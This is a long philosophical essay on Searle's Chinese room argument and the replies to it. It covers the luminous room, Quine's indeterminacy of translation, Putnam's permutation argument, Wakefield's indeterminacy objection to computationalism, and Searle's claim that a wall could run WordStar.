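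Computationalism wouldn't have this protection if it were a definition of an English word. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two imaginary cases that persuaded most philosophers, without any experiments, that "justified true belief" is not what we mean by "knowledge". If a computationalist claimed that "understands" means "runs such-and-such a program", the room would be a good counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker says that Searle is merely exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people hesitate to use unless certain stereotypical conditions hold.

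Wakefield says that Searle's argument begs the question. Its crucial premise is that the operator could run the program without thereby coming to understand Chinese, and Searle supports this by saying that he obviously would not understand. But if computationalism is true, understanding consists in running the program, whether we credit it to the operator or to the whole system, so the absence of understanding would be only apparent. Anyone who treats that appearance as decisive therefore assumes either that computationalism is false or that understanding can't be present where it seems to be absent, and computationalists accept neither assumption.

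Searle had heard a version of this complaint by 1980, and he answered that he was not relying on an intuition. He said it was a plain fact that he didn't understand Chinese, and that the same fact would hold in the room. He didn't understand Chinese when he wrote his reply, and no computationalist would dispute this, because he was not running a program for Chinese. The dispute is about whether he would understand it in the room. If computationalism is true, running the program makes all the difference to whether he understands. Nobody has ever been in this situation, so Searle was predicting what would be true in it, and the prediction depends on what understanding is.

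Another of Searle's answers is harder to dismiss. He said that when physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, they discovered new facts about the structure of tables. But he thought we already knew all the relevant facts about thermostats when some people claimed that thermostats have beliefs. One could likewise say that the room has baskets, rules and shapes, but no hidden structure to find.

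It seems right that the room contains no hidden structure, but we can know all about a thing without knowing what it amounts to. The ancient Babylonians tracked both the morning star and the evening star, and had to work out that they were a single planet. To do that, they needed a theory that connected two things they could already see.

### A magnet in a dark room

Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a more elaborate example of this in their reply to Searle, which appeared alongside his article in *Scientific American* in 1990. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who tests this by standing in a dark room and waving a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, this should produce electromagnetic waves, and therefore light, but the room stays dark.

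The critic then offers an argument with the same structure as Searle's. Electricity and magnetism are forces. The essential property of light is luminousness. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminousness nor suffice for it, as is obvious from the room. So light can't be electricity and magnetism.

We know roughly why the critic is wrong. Waving a magnet once a second does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is about one cycle per second, whereas that of visible light is around five hundred trillion. The critic knew that the magnet was moving and that he couldn't see any light, but he had no theory of how these facts were related, so his inability to imagine light coming from a magnet was worthless as evidence.

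The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, because they thought that brains transform patterns of activity rather than manipulating symbols by rules. But they objected to the kind of argument he used. If that kind of argument fails against Maxwell, Searle has to explain why it is any better against computationalism.

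Searle answered the luminous room argument by saying that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers. That is true of symbols as abstract patterns, but the operator is moving pieces of paper around, which is as physical as waving a magnet. Chalmers parodied the step from abstract programs to running ones by arguing that following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake, because recipes are purely syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. The luminous room therefore survives Searle's answer, but it supports only a modest conclusion, since a theory isn't shown to be true just because an argument against it also fails against a true theory.

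Ned Block attacked the use of intuition more directly in his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block said that the argument gets its force from intuitions that certain entities don't think, and that such intuitions sometimes can and should give way. He added that we may need to change our concept of understanding to fit a reality in which certain computer robots belong to the same *natural kind* as human beings. A natural kind is a class whose members share an underlying nature, such as gold or water, unlike a class such as "things weighing more than a kilogram". Block's second point is close to the essentialist reply that Wakefield developed more than twenty years later.

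The intuition also seems to apply to brains, which is a further reason to distrust it. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until one could walk into it like a mill. Inside, he said, one would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that no machine could think. But someone walking through an enlarged brain would likewise see only cells releasing chemicals onto each other. Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens learn that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans think.

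Searle was sure that brains think, so he couldn't accept the intuition in its general form. He had to say that it is right about rule books but wrong about brains. Perhaps it is, but then we need a reason to trust it in one case and not the other, and his argument will depend mostly on that reason.

### Whether slowness matters

Some critics think the room misleads us because Searle asks us to imagine answers that arrive as if from a native speaker, but we picture someone shuffling paper, which would be far too slow. If each answer took a trillion steps and the operator completed one step per second without sleeping, the people outside would wait about 32,000 years for each answer.

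Pinker also uses the luminous room. The critic of Maxwell moves the magnet by hand, which slows the waves down until we no longer see them as light. Similarly, Pinker says, Searle slows down the mental computations until we no longer think of them as understanding, since understanding usually happens much faster. Dennett goes further in "Fast Thinking" (1987), saying that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not practically intelligent, however complex it is.

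Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing in 1989 that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle's claim was about understanding, not quick-wittedness. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

Maudlin seems to be right about understanding. Dennett's point is about how well a creature copes with its surroundings, which depends on what is happening around it. Someone who reads *War and Peace* very slowly may be useless in an emergency but might still understand the novel.

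An appeal to speed can't help computationalists much. If slowness only distorts our intuitions, as Pinker's comparison suggests, then we can try to correct for it by imagining an operator who carries out a trillion steps in a fraction of a second. Many people will still feel that he is only moving shapes around. If instead speed is part of what understanding is, as Dennett's remark might suggest, then the slow room doesn't understand Chinese after all. Computationalists would then have to revise strong AI to the claim that anything that runs the right program *fast enough* understands, and Searle could repeat his argument with the faster operator.

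The magnet example has the same ambiguity. Waves of one cycle per second belong to the same physical family as light, but nobody can see by them, and most people wouldn't call them light. Someone might say that slow computation is likewise related to understanding without being an example of it. Once we have a theory of how the two are related, it hardly matters whether we call slow computation understanding.

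### Whether understanding is like pain

Kripke himself denied that pain could be like water. He used the example of heat, which physicists identify with the motion of molecules. It may seem that heat could have existed without this motion. Kripke explained this by saying that we are imagining something other than heat that gives people the *sensation* of heat. This explanation works because heat and the sensation of heat can each occur without the other; a fire, for example, would still be hot if nobody could feel it.

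Another proposal is that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. Here too, it seems that there could have been pain without the firing. But in this case we can't say that we are only imagining something that feels like pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. And a state that doesn't hurt isn't pain, whatever the nerve fibres are doing. Unlike water, pain has no underlying nature that could be present without the feeling.

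If understanding is like this, the essentialist reply fails. The operator doesn't seem to himself to understand Chinese, and there would be nothing more for science to find out.

Searle's later work on consciousness points in this direction. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he argued that, with consciousness, the appearance *is* the reality. Paul Churchland, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, found "a profound tension" in Searle's position, because Searle wanted mental phenomena to be natural and caused by the brain, but also irreducible to the brain's non-mental features. In 2013 Terry Horgan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, said the real moral of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality requires states with an intrinsic phenomenal character, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them.

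Feelings seem to be a harder case for computationalists than beliefs are. In 1978, two years before he criticised Searle for relying on intuition, Block described a case in which every citizen of China gets a list of phone numbers and calls them whenever their own phone rings, so that the calls match the pattern of neurons firing in someone in pain. It is hard to believe that the population as a whole would then be in pain, beyond any pain that individual citizens felt. Block can take this intuition about pain seriously while dismissing Searle's intuition about thought, if thought and pain differ in the way Kripke's contrast suggests.

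There are ordinary reasons to think that a person can understand something without feeling that she does, and can feel that she understands when she doesn't. A woman in a dreamless sleep still understands English. A student can be sure that he understands a proof and then discover, when he tries to use it, that he didn't. Pain is different, because a person who feels nothing is not in pain, and no one discovers that a headache he was sure about never hurt.

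The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more exotic example. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly answer 12, although you consciously seemed to hear and understand a question about 10 and 14. We might well say that you understood the question and that the conscious experience was irrelevant. But an essentialist can't rely much on this judgment, because he thinks intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable. The sleeping woman is a better example because her case is ordinary.

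Horgan or Searle could reply that the sleeper understands English only because of the conscious states she would have if someone woke her and spoke to her. This might be true, and it would explain why the operator, who is awake and feels no understanding, doesn't have any. But it is a theory of understanding that rivals computationalism, so its supporters would have to argue for it rather than infer it from the story of the room. The example of the sleeper also doesn't settle whether people have some special knowledge of what their own words mean.

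Given Kripke's contrast, computationalists can reasonably use the analogy with water to claim that the right program would produce beliefs about hamburgers, but they need an answer to Kripke if they also claim that it would produce the enjoyment of eating one.

### Evidence for a theory of content

Even if content is more like water than like pain, computationalism has much less evidence behind it than the theory that water is H2O. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues made water by burning hydrogen in oxygen, and also broke water down to recover the hydrogen. Evidence of this kind did not depend on anyone's opinion about unusual cases. Computationalists can't yet do anything comparable with a belief. The king of Siam was wrong about ice, but his doubt was not unreasonable, because he had only an ambassador's word to go on.

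The essentialist can answer that computationalism doesn't have to be an established theory for the reply to work. Searle claimed to have refuted it. If it is an open scientific hypothesis, an intuition about an imaginary room can't refute it, although it might reasonably make us a little more sceptical. This answer is good, but it gives us no reason to believe that strong AI is true. In Wakefield's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a theory of meaning gets its support from its explanatory power, and computationalism still needs that support.

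One might look for support for the essentialist reply in successful psychology. It would be impressive if researchers had a program that explained in detail how people understand stories, including which questions take longest to answer, which mistakes children make and which abilities people lose after particular brain injuries. Fodor claimed in 1980 that there was already considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols, and he complained that Searle had no alternative explanation.

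Such evidence would show that thinking *involves* computation, though, which is less than computationalists need. A bank's software explains well how the number in my account goes up and down. But the law and what shops will accept make it a number of pounds, and studying the software wouldn't reveal this. Fodor's concession to Searle in the same reply shows that he was aware of the gap.

Another problem is that every uncontroversial sample of thought comes from a living brain, so if the samples share a program, they also share a good deal of biology. Kripke and Putnam's method is to look for the common nature of the samples, and here there are at least two candidates. Searle could use the same method to conclude that the nature of content is biological, in which case the room would be like the liquid on Twin Earth.

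We can't easily decide between the candidates by considering a case that separates them. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn suggested, you would probably keep talking exactly as before, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn was right that this is hard to believe. But a computationalist who has told us to ignore our intuitions about the room can't consistently ask us to trust them about the surgery. Performing the operation wouldn't help much either, because the patient would say the same things afterwards whichever theory was true.

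The evidence would have to be less direct. Some children who lose the left half of the brain early in life develop language using the right half. If psychologists found that a single computational explanation covered what these children and everyone else understand, and that adding details about the tissue didn't improve it, that would be some reason to think the tissue doesn't matter. If they had to keep mentioning chemistry, the child's body or the objects around the child, that would count against computationalism. Searle's view needs similar support, since he never identified the causal powers by which brains are supposed to produce intentionality.

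A theory of content must above all explain the ordinary cases with which it began, including the difference between understanding a word and merely handling its shape. People notice this difference when they copy out an address in an alphabet they can't read, and the operator notices it when he turns from the English stories to the Chinese ones. Similarly, a theory of water can have surprising consequences, but it must still distinguish water from gin. Wakefield thinks computationalism has trouble with a distinction this basic, because it is unclear how facts about a program could distinguish symbols that mean something from symbols that are only being moved around.

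## The indeterminacy argument

Wakefield turned this difficulty into an argument against computationalism. Philosophers had been discussing related difficulties about language since 1960, when Quine used an example about a rabbit to argue that translation is indeterminate.

### A word for rabbits

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on many occasions. People agree when a rabbit is present and disagree otherwise.

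Whenever there is a rabbit about, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet that are still on the animal, and rabbit stages, which are brief stretches of a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" applied to these instead of to rabbits, people would agree and disagree on exactly the same occasions. According to *Concept Alignment* (2024), infinitely many candidates fit whatever the linguist can learn from the speaker's behaviour. But *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) points out that Quine never explicitly claimed there were infinitely many. He seems to have worried more that some candidates can never be distinguished from the true meaning, because they apply to all the same scenes.

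The linguist might try a cleverer question, pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and no if it means "undetached rabbit part". But to ask this, she needs the local expression for "is the same as". If people say yes, she can conclude either that "gavagai" means "rabbit" and the expression means "is the same as", or that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" and the expression means "belongs to the same animal as". She can keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting her translation of the other expression.

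Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these things the word refers to, and called this the *inscrutability of reference*. He also defended the *indeterminacy of translation*, a claim about whole sentences. Two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate some of their sentences into English sentences that nobody would accept as equivalent. He later said that the rabbit example illustrated at best the inscrutability of reference.

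### Nothing to find out

Nobody will ever discover how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but he had some definite number. The evidence *underdetermines* the answer. Sherlock Holmes's blood type, by contrast, is *indeterminate*. Arthur Conan Doyle never specified it, and all the relevant facts, known and unknown, fit more than one answer.

*Objections to Quine* (2017), a course handout on Searle's response to Quine, reports an objection from the linguist Noam Chomsky. He thought Quine had shown only that a translation goes beyond the evidence for it, which is relatively trivial, since theories in every science do so. On that reading, the linguist's problem would be like our ignorance about Caesar. Quine answered that the rival manuals would fit the whole distribution of matter, not just what the linguist happens to observe. Even someone who knew the position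 of every particle in the speakers' brains would have no way to choose between them. Gregory, in an article on the same dispute, accordingly states the thesis as the claim that no fact of the matter determines the correct translation of any term.

People who cite Quine often mean something weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and Eisenstadt appealed to *Word and Object* for the point that, on the evidence we have, we can never be certain that another person understands something. This uncertainty doesn't threaten computationalism, because we might be unsure what other people understand even if the theory is right about what their understanding consists in.

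Research on how children learn words doesn't settle Quine's question either. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* showed that learners can cope with infinitely many candidate meanings if they find some more plausible than others, and calculated how weak these preferences can be. This may help explain why children who hear "rabbit" all guess that it means rabbits, but their guess is correct only if there is a fact about what the adults mean.

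Wakefield's argument requires the meaning of a program's symbols to be indeterminate, not just hard to work out. The symbols could have a definite meaning even if we couldn't easily tell what it was.

### Moving everything at once

Hilary Putnam gave a general version of Quine's problem in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He showed that one can change what the words of a language refer to without changing which of its sentences are true.

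An *interpretation* of a language starts with a collection of objects. It gives each name *a* one of these objects, I(*a*), and gives each predicate *P*, such as "is burned", the set I(*P*) of objects that the predicate is true of. The sentence "*a* is *P*" is true if I(*a*) belongs to I(*P*). A *permutation* π moves the objects around: it sends each object to an object in the collection, never sends two objects to the same one, and leaves none out. We can use π to define a second interpretation, J:

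- For every name *a*, J(*a*) = π(I(*a*)).
- For every predicate *P*, J(*P*) = {π(*d*) : *d* belongs to I(*P*)}.

(Some predicates, such as "ate", apply to pairs of objects. For these we move both members of each pair.)

Suppose there are only three objects: a hamburger, a customer and the moon. The language has two names, "Lunch" for the hamburger and "Joe" for the customer, and one predicate, "is burned", which is true only of the hamburger. Let π send the hamburger to the moon, the moon to the customer, and the customer to the hamburger.

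| | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Lunch" refers to | the hamburger | the moon |
| "Joe" refers to | the customer | the hamburger |
| "is burned" is true of | the hamburger only | the moon only |
| "Lunch is burned" | true | true |
| "Joe is burned" | false | false |
| "Something is burned" | true | true |
| "Everything is burned" | false | false |

On the permuted interpretation, "is burned" is true of whatever π puts in the place of a burned thing, which here is the moon, so it no longer means *burned*. "Lunch is burned" is still true, because we have also used π to change the reference of the name, and "lunch" now refers to the moon.

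This works for any number of objects, names and predicates. If I(*a*) belongs to I(*P*), then π(I(*a*)) belongs to J(*P*) by definition. Conversely, if π(I(*a*)) belongs to J(*P*), then π sends some member of I(*P*) to it, and since π never sends two objects to the same one, that member is I(*a*). So "*a* is *P*" has the same truth value on both interpretations. The truth of a sentence with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, so these sentences keep their truth values too. Sentences with "everything" and "something" keep theirs because π reaches every object exactly once.

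We can't rule out the permuted interpretation by considering what would be true in other circumstances, for example if the cook had been more careful. Putnam showed that we can choose a suitable permutation for each possible situation. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation.

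### The same program with different meanings

Putnam's argument is about sentences and their truth, but computers provide similar cases. In *Language as Social Software*, Parikh describes a machine program that stores the string "aa" in one place, "aaa" in another and "aaaaaa" in a third. If a string of *n* letters stands for the number *n*, the program has multiplied 2 by 3 to get 6.

But under that code an empty string stands for 0, and someone might prefer to write 0 as "a", 1 as "aa" and so on. The same steps then start with 1 and 2 and end with 5. The program is now computing the function (*m* + 1) × (*n* + 1) − 1, which gives 11 for 2 and 3, where multiplication gives 6. Parikh concludes that nobody can tell from the machine program alone which function it computes, and calls this a precise analogue of Quine's thesis.

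Fodor gave another example in 1978. One programmer writes a simulation of the Six-Day War, whose symbols stand for tanks and soldiers. Another writes a program for a game of chess, whose symbols stand for knights and bishops. By an unlikely accident, a computer translates both programs into the same simple instructions, which it then carries out, so nothing in those instructions makes them about tanks rather than bishops.

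The permutation argument applies to complex programs as well as simple ones, so a computationalist can't rule out rival interpretations by appealing to a program that could discuss restaurants, politics and its childhood. If one interpretation makes the right sentences true, so does its permuted counterpart, however many sentences there are. And a program that handles symbols by their shape goes through the same steps on either interpretation.

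The numerical example and the war game involve derived intentionality, though. A programmer chose the code, so there is an answer to what the machine was computing, and the programmer knows it, but that answer comes from outside the program. Computationalists want to explain original intentionality, so they can't appeal to a programmer to explain what a person's thoughts are about.

### Wakefield's argument in steps

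Wakefield argues that computationalism cannot explain the ordinary distinction between content and the sheer manipulation of symbols, and so is not an adequate account of content. He adds that this conclusion depends on the assumption that the content of thought is "interestingly determinate". Call the symbols in a system, the rules by which their shapes lead to other shapes, and the steps the system takes the *computational facts* about it. With an ordinary customer as the example, we can reconstruct the argument like this:

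1. If computationalism is true, the computational facts about the customer settle every fact about what her states mean and whether they mean anything.
2. These computational facts fit two incompatible descriptions. On one, she believes that her hamburger is burned. On the other, shapes in her head lead to other shapes and none of them means anything.
3. Therefore the computational facts do not settle which description is correct.
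4. There is a fact about which description is correct, namely that she believes her hamburger is burned.
5. Therefore computationalism is false.

Searle's room illustrates the second step. A Chinese speaker and the room's operator might run the same program, but while the speaker is thinking about hamburgers, the operator seems to be only moving shapes around. Searle inferred directly that running the program doesn't produce understanding. In the rebuilt argument, the comparison is supposed to show that the program doesn't determine meaning.

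Step 4 is the determinacy premise. Without it, a computationalist could accept steps 1 to 3 and say that there are no facts about meaning beyond those the computational facts determine, and that people's thoughts are indeterminate too. Or she could give up content altogether. *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind* argues that a computational theory has no need for content, since neither the input nor the processing depends on it. It concludes that anyone who takes such a theory as the foundation of psychology should apply Ockham's razor and drop content. The article notes that Searle started from the same facts about computation, but he took the absence of meanings in the program as a reason to reject the theory.

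Wakefield's argument about computation has the same form as an argument about behaviour that Searle had used against Quine. In a 1987 article, as *Objections to Quine* explains, Searle agreed that if behaviourism is true, there is no fact about whether someone means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". But he thought there obviously is such a fact, because he knew which he meant, so he concluded that behaviourism is false. Whether he was entitled to be so sure depends on the evidence that thought is determinate.

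### Water, or merely H2O?

Whether steps 1 to 5 are valid depends on what "fit" means. If it means that either description could be true with all the computational facts the same, the conclusion follows. But if it means only that we can't tell from the program which description is true, step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, just as our ignorance about Caesar's hair doesn't show that there was no fact about it.

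Computationalists will reject step 2 on the strict reading, because on their theory the right program cannot run while its symbols mean nothing. If someone gave a chemist a complete list of the molecules in a glass and then asked whether the glass contained water or merely H2O, the chemist would say that this isn't a real choice. Computationalists can say the same about the choice between having a belief about hamburgers and merely running the program for one.

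This is a good reply. It means that nobody can support step 2 just by observing that a description of a program never mentions meaning, since a list of molecules needn't mention water either.

But chemists can also say how water differs from other liquids, and Wakefield can reasonably expect computationalists to say how meaningful symbols differ from meaningless ones. They can offer an answer for everyday cases. When a customer copies out a menu in an alphabet she can't read, the shapes have little effect on her beyond guiding her hand. When she reads a menu in English, the word "hamburger" also affects what she expects, what she tells the waiter and whether she complains when a salad arrives. The English symbols interact with many others in her head, so the difference between reading and copying can be computational. The operator's English differs from his Chinese in the same way.

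Wakefield's supporters could then ask whether all of the customer's symbols together mean anything. According to computationalism, her expectations and complaints consist of more symbols, which her brain also handles by their shape, so perhaps the entire pattern means nothing, however elaborate it is. This is a fair question, but it no longer concerns an *ordinary* distinction. We often come across writing that one person understands and another merely copies, but nobody has come across a set of symbols that interact exactly as those in a whole human mind do and yet mean nothing. Someone who finds this possibility obvious is relying on much the same judgement as Searle.

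### Which content, or any at all?

The examples from Quine and Putnam would help Wakefield if they supported step 2, because they don't depend on that judgement, but they concern a different question. Wakefield asked whether there is content or merely syntax, while Quine asked *which* content a word has. All of Quine's candidates for "gavagai" are meanings, so his example doesn't show that the word might mean nothing. Someone who means "undetached rabbit part" by it still understands her own language. If a program left open only questions like Quine's, a supporter of strong AI could say that running it guarantees thought but leaves the subject of the thought slightly vague.

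Wakefield seems to have regarded the two problems as separate but related. In another 2003 article, *Fodor on Inscrutability*, he argued that Fodor had failed to solve the problem Quine raised for attempts to explain meaning in scientific terms.

The permutation argument comes closer to what he needs. Quine's candidates all have something to do with rabbits, but a permutation can make "Lunch" refer to any object. If nothing about a program makes one of its symbols stand for a hamburger rather than the moon or the number nine, it is tempting to say that the symbol doesn't stand for anything. The philosopher Colin McGinn raises a related worry in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*. He seems to suggest that indeterminate meanings would have no fixed identity, which is quite different from having blurred borders. We can make sense of a colour between red and orange, but it is much harder to make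 sense of a belief that has a subject when nothing settles whether that subject is lunch or the moon.

Still, a computationalist could deny that having no particular content means having no content. A permutation preserves a good deal of structure. On both interpretations in the table, "Lunch" and "Joe" refer to different things, and exactly one thing satisfies "is burned". So perhaps a program determines the structure of what its symbols describe and leaves open only which objects occupy which places in it. That structure would give a thought about lunch some content, though very little.

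A variation on the argument combines Quine's question with Wakefield's. Quine noticed that we can map each object to something outside the collection instead of to another object in it, as long as no two objects map to the same thing. Suppose we map the hamburger, the customer and the moon to different slips of paper in the operator's room. "Lunch" now refers to a slip of paper, "is burned" is true of that slip alone, and every sentence keeps its truth value. Beliefs that seemed to be about a restaurant are now about slips of paper. This is quite close to the contrast in the room, where the Chinese speaker thinks about hamburgers and the operator thinks about shapes.

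This isn't quite the same as Wakefield's contrast. Thoughts about pieces of paper have content too, so the operator is a misleading example of pure syntax. As *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) observes, Searle in the room understands his instructions and knows that Chinese is a language whose symbols refer to things in a world he knows. A purely syntactic system would have neither this understanding nor this knowledge.

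We could therefore change the second description in step 2 to say that the customer's symbols refer to the moon, or to slips of paper, instead of saying that they mean nothing. The argument would then rest on a proof rather than on our ability to imagine a mindless copy of a mind. The chemist's answer is less effective against this version. If a computationalist claims that being in a certain computational state just *is* believing something about a hamburger, a critic can propose that it just *is* believing something about the moon. People who disagreed about what water was could examine samples. Here the program is the same on both proposals, so to prefer the hamburger, the computationalist must appeal to something beyond the program, such as the fact that hamburgers tend to cause the state, and then the program would no longer be enough by itself.

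### Whether intuition comes back in

Wakefield rejected Searle's argument because it depended on an intuition, but the determinacy premise, which no experiment established, looks like an intuition too. If science can correct us about whether there is understanding in the room, perhaps it can also correct us about whether our thoughts have definite contents.

Wakefield calls the premise arguable but plausible, and presents his conclusion as depending on it. His complaint against Searle leaves him some room to appeal to intuition here, since it concerned intuitions about *non-standard* cases, and a customer thinking about her lunch is a standard one. This suggests a defence of the premise, though it is a reconstruction. A theory of content has to explain the ordinary beliefs it began with, and one of the most ordinary facts about them is that a belief about a hamburger isn't a belief about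 the moon.

The defence is reasonable, but science could still overturn the premise. Before 1905, most people would have said that there is always a fact about whether two distant events happen at the same time. This was a judgement that something about ordinary events is determinate. Einstein showed that there is no such fact until we choose a frame of reference. Something similar could happen with thought. However, physicists accepted Einstein's conclusion because they had strong evidence for his theory, and computationalists don't yet have comparable evidence. Until they do, it seems fair to treat the determinate contents of ordinary thoughts as evidence against computationalism.

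The premise's plausibility also depends on which rival interpretations it has to exclude. It is hard to deny that the customer means something, or that she is thinking about a hamburger rather than a slip of paper. It is much less clear that she has ever meant "hamburger" in a way that excludes "undetached hamburger part". Wakefield's use of "interestingly" suggests that he doesn't need thought to be determinate in every respect. An argument based on Quine's example of rabbit parts would need a far stronger premise than one based on the example of the moon.

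The charge of readmitting intuition is more serious for step 2 than for the determinacy premise. If step 2 means that a complete human program could run while meaning nothing, the case is as strange as any of Searle's, and the essentialist reply applies in full. If it means that the program can be interpreted as being about either hamburgers or the moon, it doesn't rely on intuitions about strange cases. But it then assumes that the computational facts include only what happens among the symbols, and a computationalist who counts the symbols' links to the world as part of the computation will deny this.

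Wakefield concludes, fairly cautiously, that computationalism and strong AI are viable only if they can answer the indeterminacy objection, and that it is unclear how they could. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* reads Searle's original argument similarly, as a demand that people who believe in machine understanding explain how it arises when the symbol manipulator understands nothing. The demand is reasonable, but a computationalist could accept it and remain just as hopeful. The permutation argument makes the demand more specific by identifying something that no addition to the program can supply.

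## Does physics settle which program a machine runs?

Wakefield assumes that there are computational facts about the customer and that only the meaning of her symbols is in doubt. Searle made the same assumption in 1980. The first premise of his general argument, that programs are purely syntactic, seemed too obvious to need much discussion. But the premise can mean several things, and by 1990 Searle doubted that physics determines which program a machine is running, or whether it is running one at all.

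### Recipes and cakes

Hauser contrasts a program stored on a disk with the same program running, which shows that the premise "programs are purely syntactic" is ambiguous. It is true of the stored text but false of the running program, which has many physical properties besides the order of its symbols.

In Chalmers's parody about crumbly cakes, the premises about recipes are plausible if they concern the words on the page, since no string of words is crumbly. But the conclusion, that following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake, is about the process of baking, so it doesn't follow from them. Searle's general argument has the same fault if it moves from what a program's text lacks to a claim about machines that run the program.

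Searle can repair this. A recipe names its ingredients, so anyone who follows it will use flour and butter, but a program doesn't name any materials. In a 2010 passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that the notion "same implemented program" picks out a class of systems regardless of what they are made of, and so leaves out the specific powers of the brain. A program is then like a recipe that says only to mix one part of the first item with two parts of the second and heat them. A cook could follow that recipe with tar and gravel, so even carrying it out, and not just writing it down, isn't sufficient for making a cake.

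So the better version of Searle's premise is that systems running the same program need only share a pattern of changes. Chalmers can accept this, because he thinks the right pattern is enough for a mind, though not for a cake. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, quotes his thesis that the right kind of computational structure "suffices for the possession of a mind". The parody therefore refutes a bad argument against strong AI, but the two sides still disagree about whether a pattern is enough for a mind.

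The word "purely" causes a different confusion. In 2002 the philosopher Georges Rey pointed out that the symbols in a computation can have meanings, and normally do, even though we specify the computation without mentioning them. A cloakroom attendant returns coats by matching numbered tickets. His rules don't mention who owns the coats, but the coats still have owners. Similarly, the fact that a program specifies symbols by their shape doesn't show that they are meaningless. Rey's point usefully corrects the slogan, but Searle needs only the weaker claim that the program doesn't *guarantee* a meaning. The attendant's rules, likewise, would work equally well for coats that nobody owned.

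### The wall that ran WordStar

In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle asked what fact about a brain could make it a computer. Turing had described machines that print 0s and 1s on a tape, but a real computer contains only voltages and other physical states that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. Computers could also be made of other things. Searle cited Block's description of one made of cats, mice and cheese, and Pylyshyn's suggestion that trained pigeons could serve as one. Nobody makes the same claim about carburettors, because we define them by the physical effects they produce.

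Searle objected that if a computer is anything whose states we can treat as 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. By that definition, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

We can see how this might work with a very short program, which goes from state A to state B, back to A and then to B again. The molecules of a wall are unlikely to be in exactly the same arrangement twice. So we can call their arrangements at four successive moments "A", "B", "A" and "B". Under these labels the wall has gone through the steps of the program. Longer programs only need more labels. Putnam had used a similar construction in 1988 to argue that ordinary objects implement every finite computation.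 If he and Searle were correct, and the right computation is also enough for a mind, then walls have minds.

Chalmers, Block and the philosopher John Haugeland all answered in much the same way that implementing a program requires more than matching one history. When a computer running WordStar displays an "h" because someone pressed the h key, it would have displayed a "j" if they had pressed j. Statements about what would have happened in other circumstances are *counterfactuals*. The labels on the wall don't support any. If a lorry had driven past, the first arrangement might have led to one that has no label. Chalmers requires that whenever a system is in a state corresponding to A, it *would* go on to a state corresponding to B, and similarly for every other state and input in the program.

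Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, add that we aren't free to choose which physical inputs lead to which physical outputs. A table of these inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis about the device, and experiments can refute it. This seems enough to rule out the claim that the wall is running WordStar.

Counterfactuals also help explain why people say that a computer responded to a key in a certain way because it was running one text editor, vi, and not another, emacs. The same key would have had a different effect if the machine had been running emacs, and this would be true even if everyone had forgotten who programmed it. This account is simpler than that of Searle, who found such explanations puzzling. He held that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, so he traced the explanations to the intentions of the people who programmed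 the machine. He compared them to saying that a book begins with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*.

### What an observer contributes

Searle had anticipated that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations between program states, would probably stop walls from counting as computers. He thought the deeper problem would remain, because syntax would still be *observer-relative*, meaning that something is a symbol only for someone who treats it as one. Scientists might discover a pattern in his brain that matched the text editor vi, just as explorers might discover rocks shaped like chairs. But the rocks wouldn't be functioning as chairs until somebody used them that way. We can likewise describe a nail as using the force of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far to travel, but Searle thought this description explains nothing about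 how hammering works.

Searle added that many of his opponents already admitted that nothing in a circuit really corresponds to multiplying 6 by 8, and that this description depends on the observer. But they insisted that the circuit really does manipulate 0s and 1s. Searle saw no reason to treat the two descriptions differently.

Preston finds several faults in this argument in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*. Watching an electronic device, or having opinions about it, doesn't change what it computes. If syntax is just shape, it doesn't depend on observers, since birds flew in V formations before there were people to see them. A property also doesn't have to belong to physics to be independent of observers, since hearts pump blood whether or not anybody treats them as pumps.

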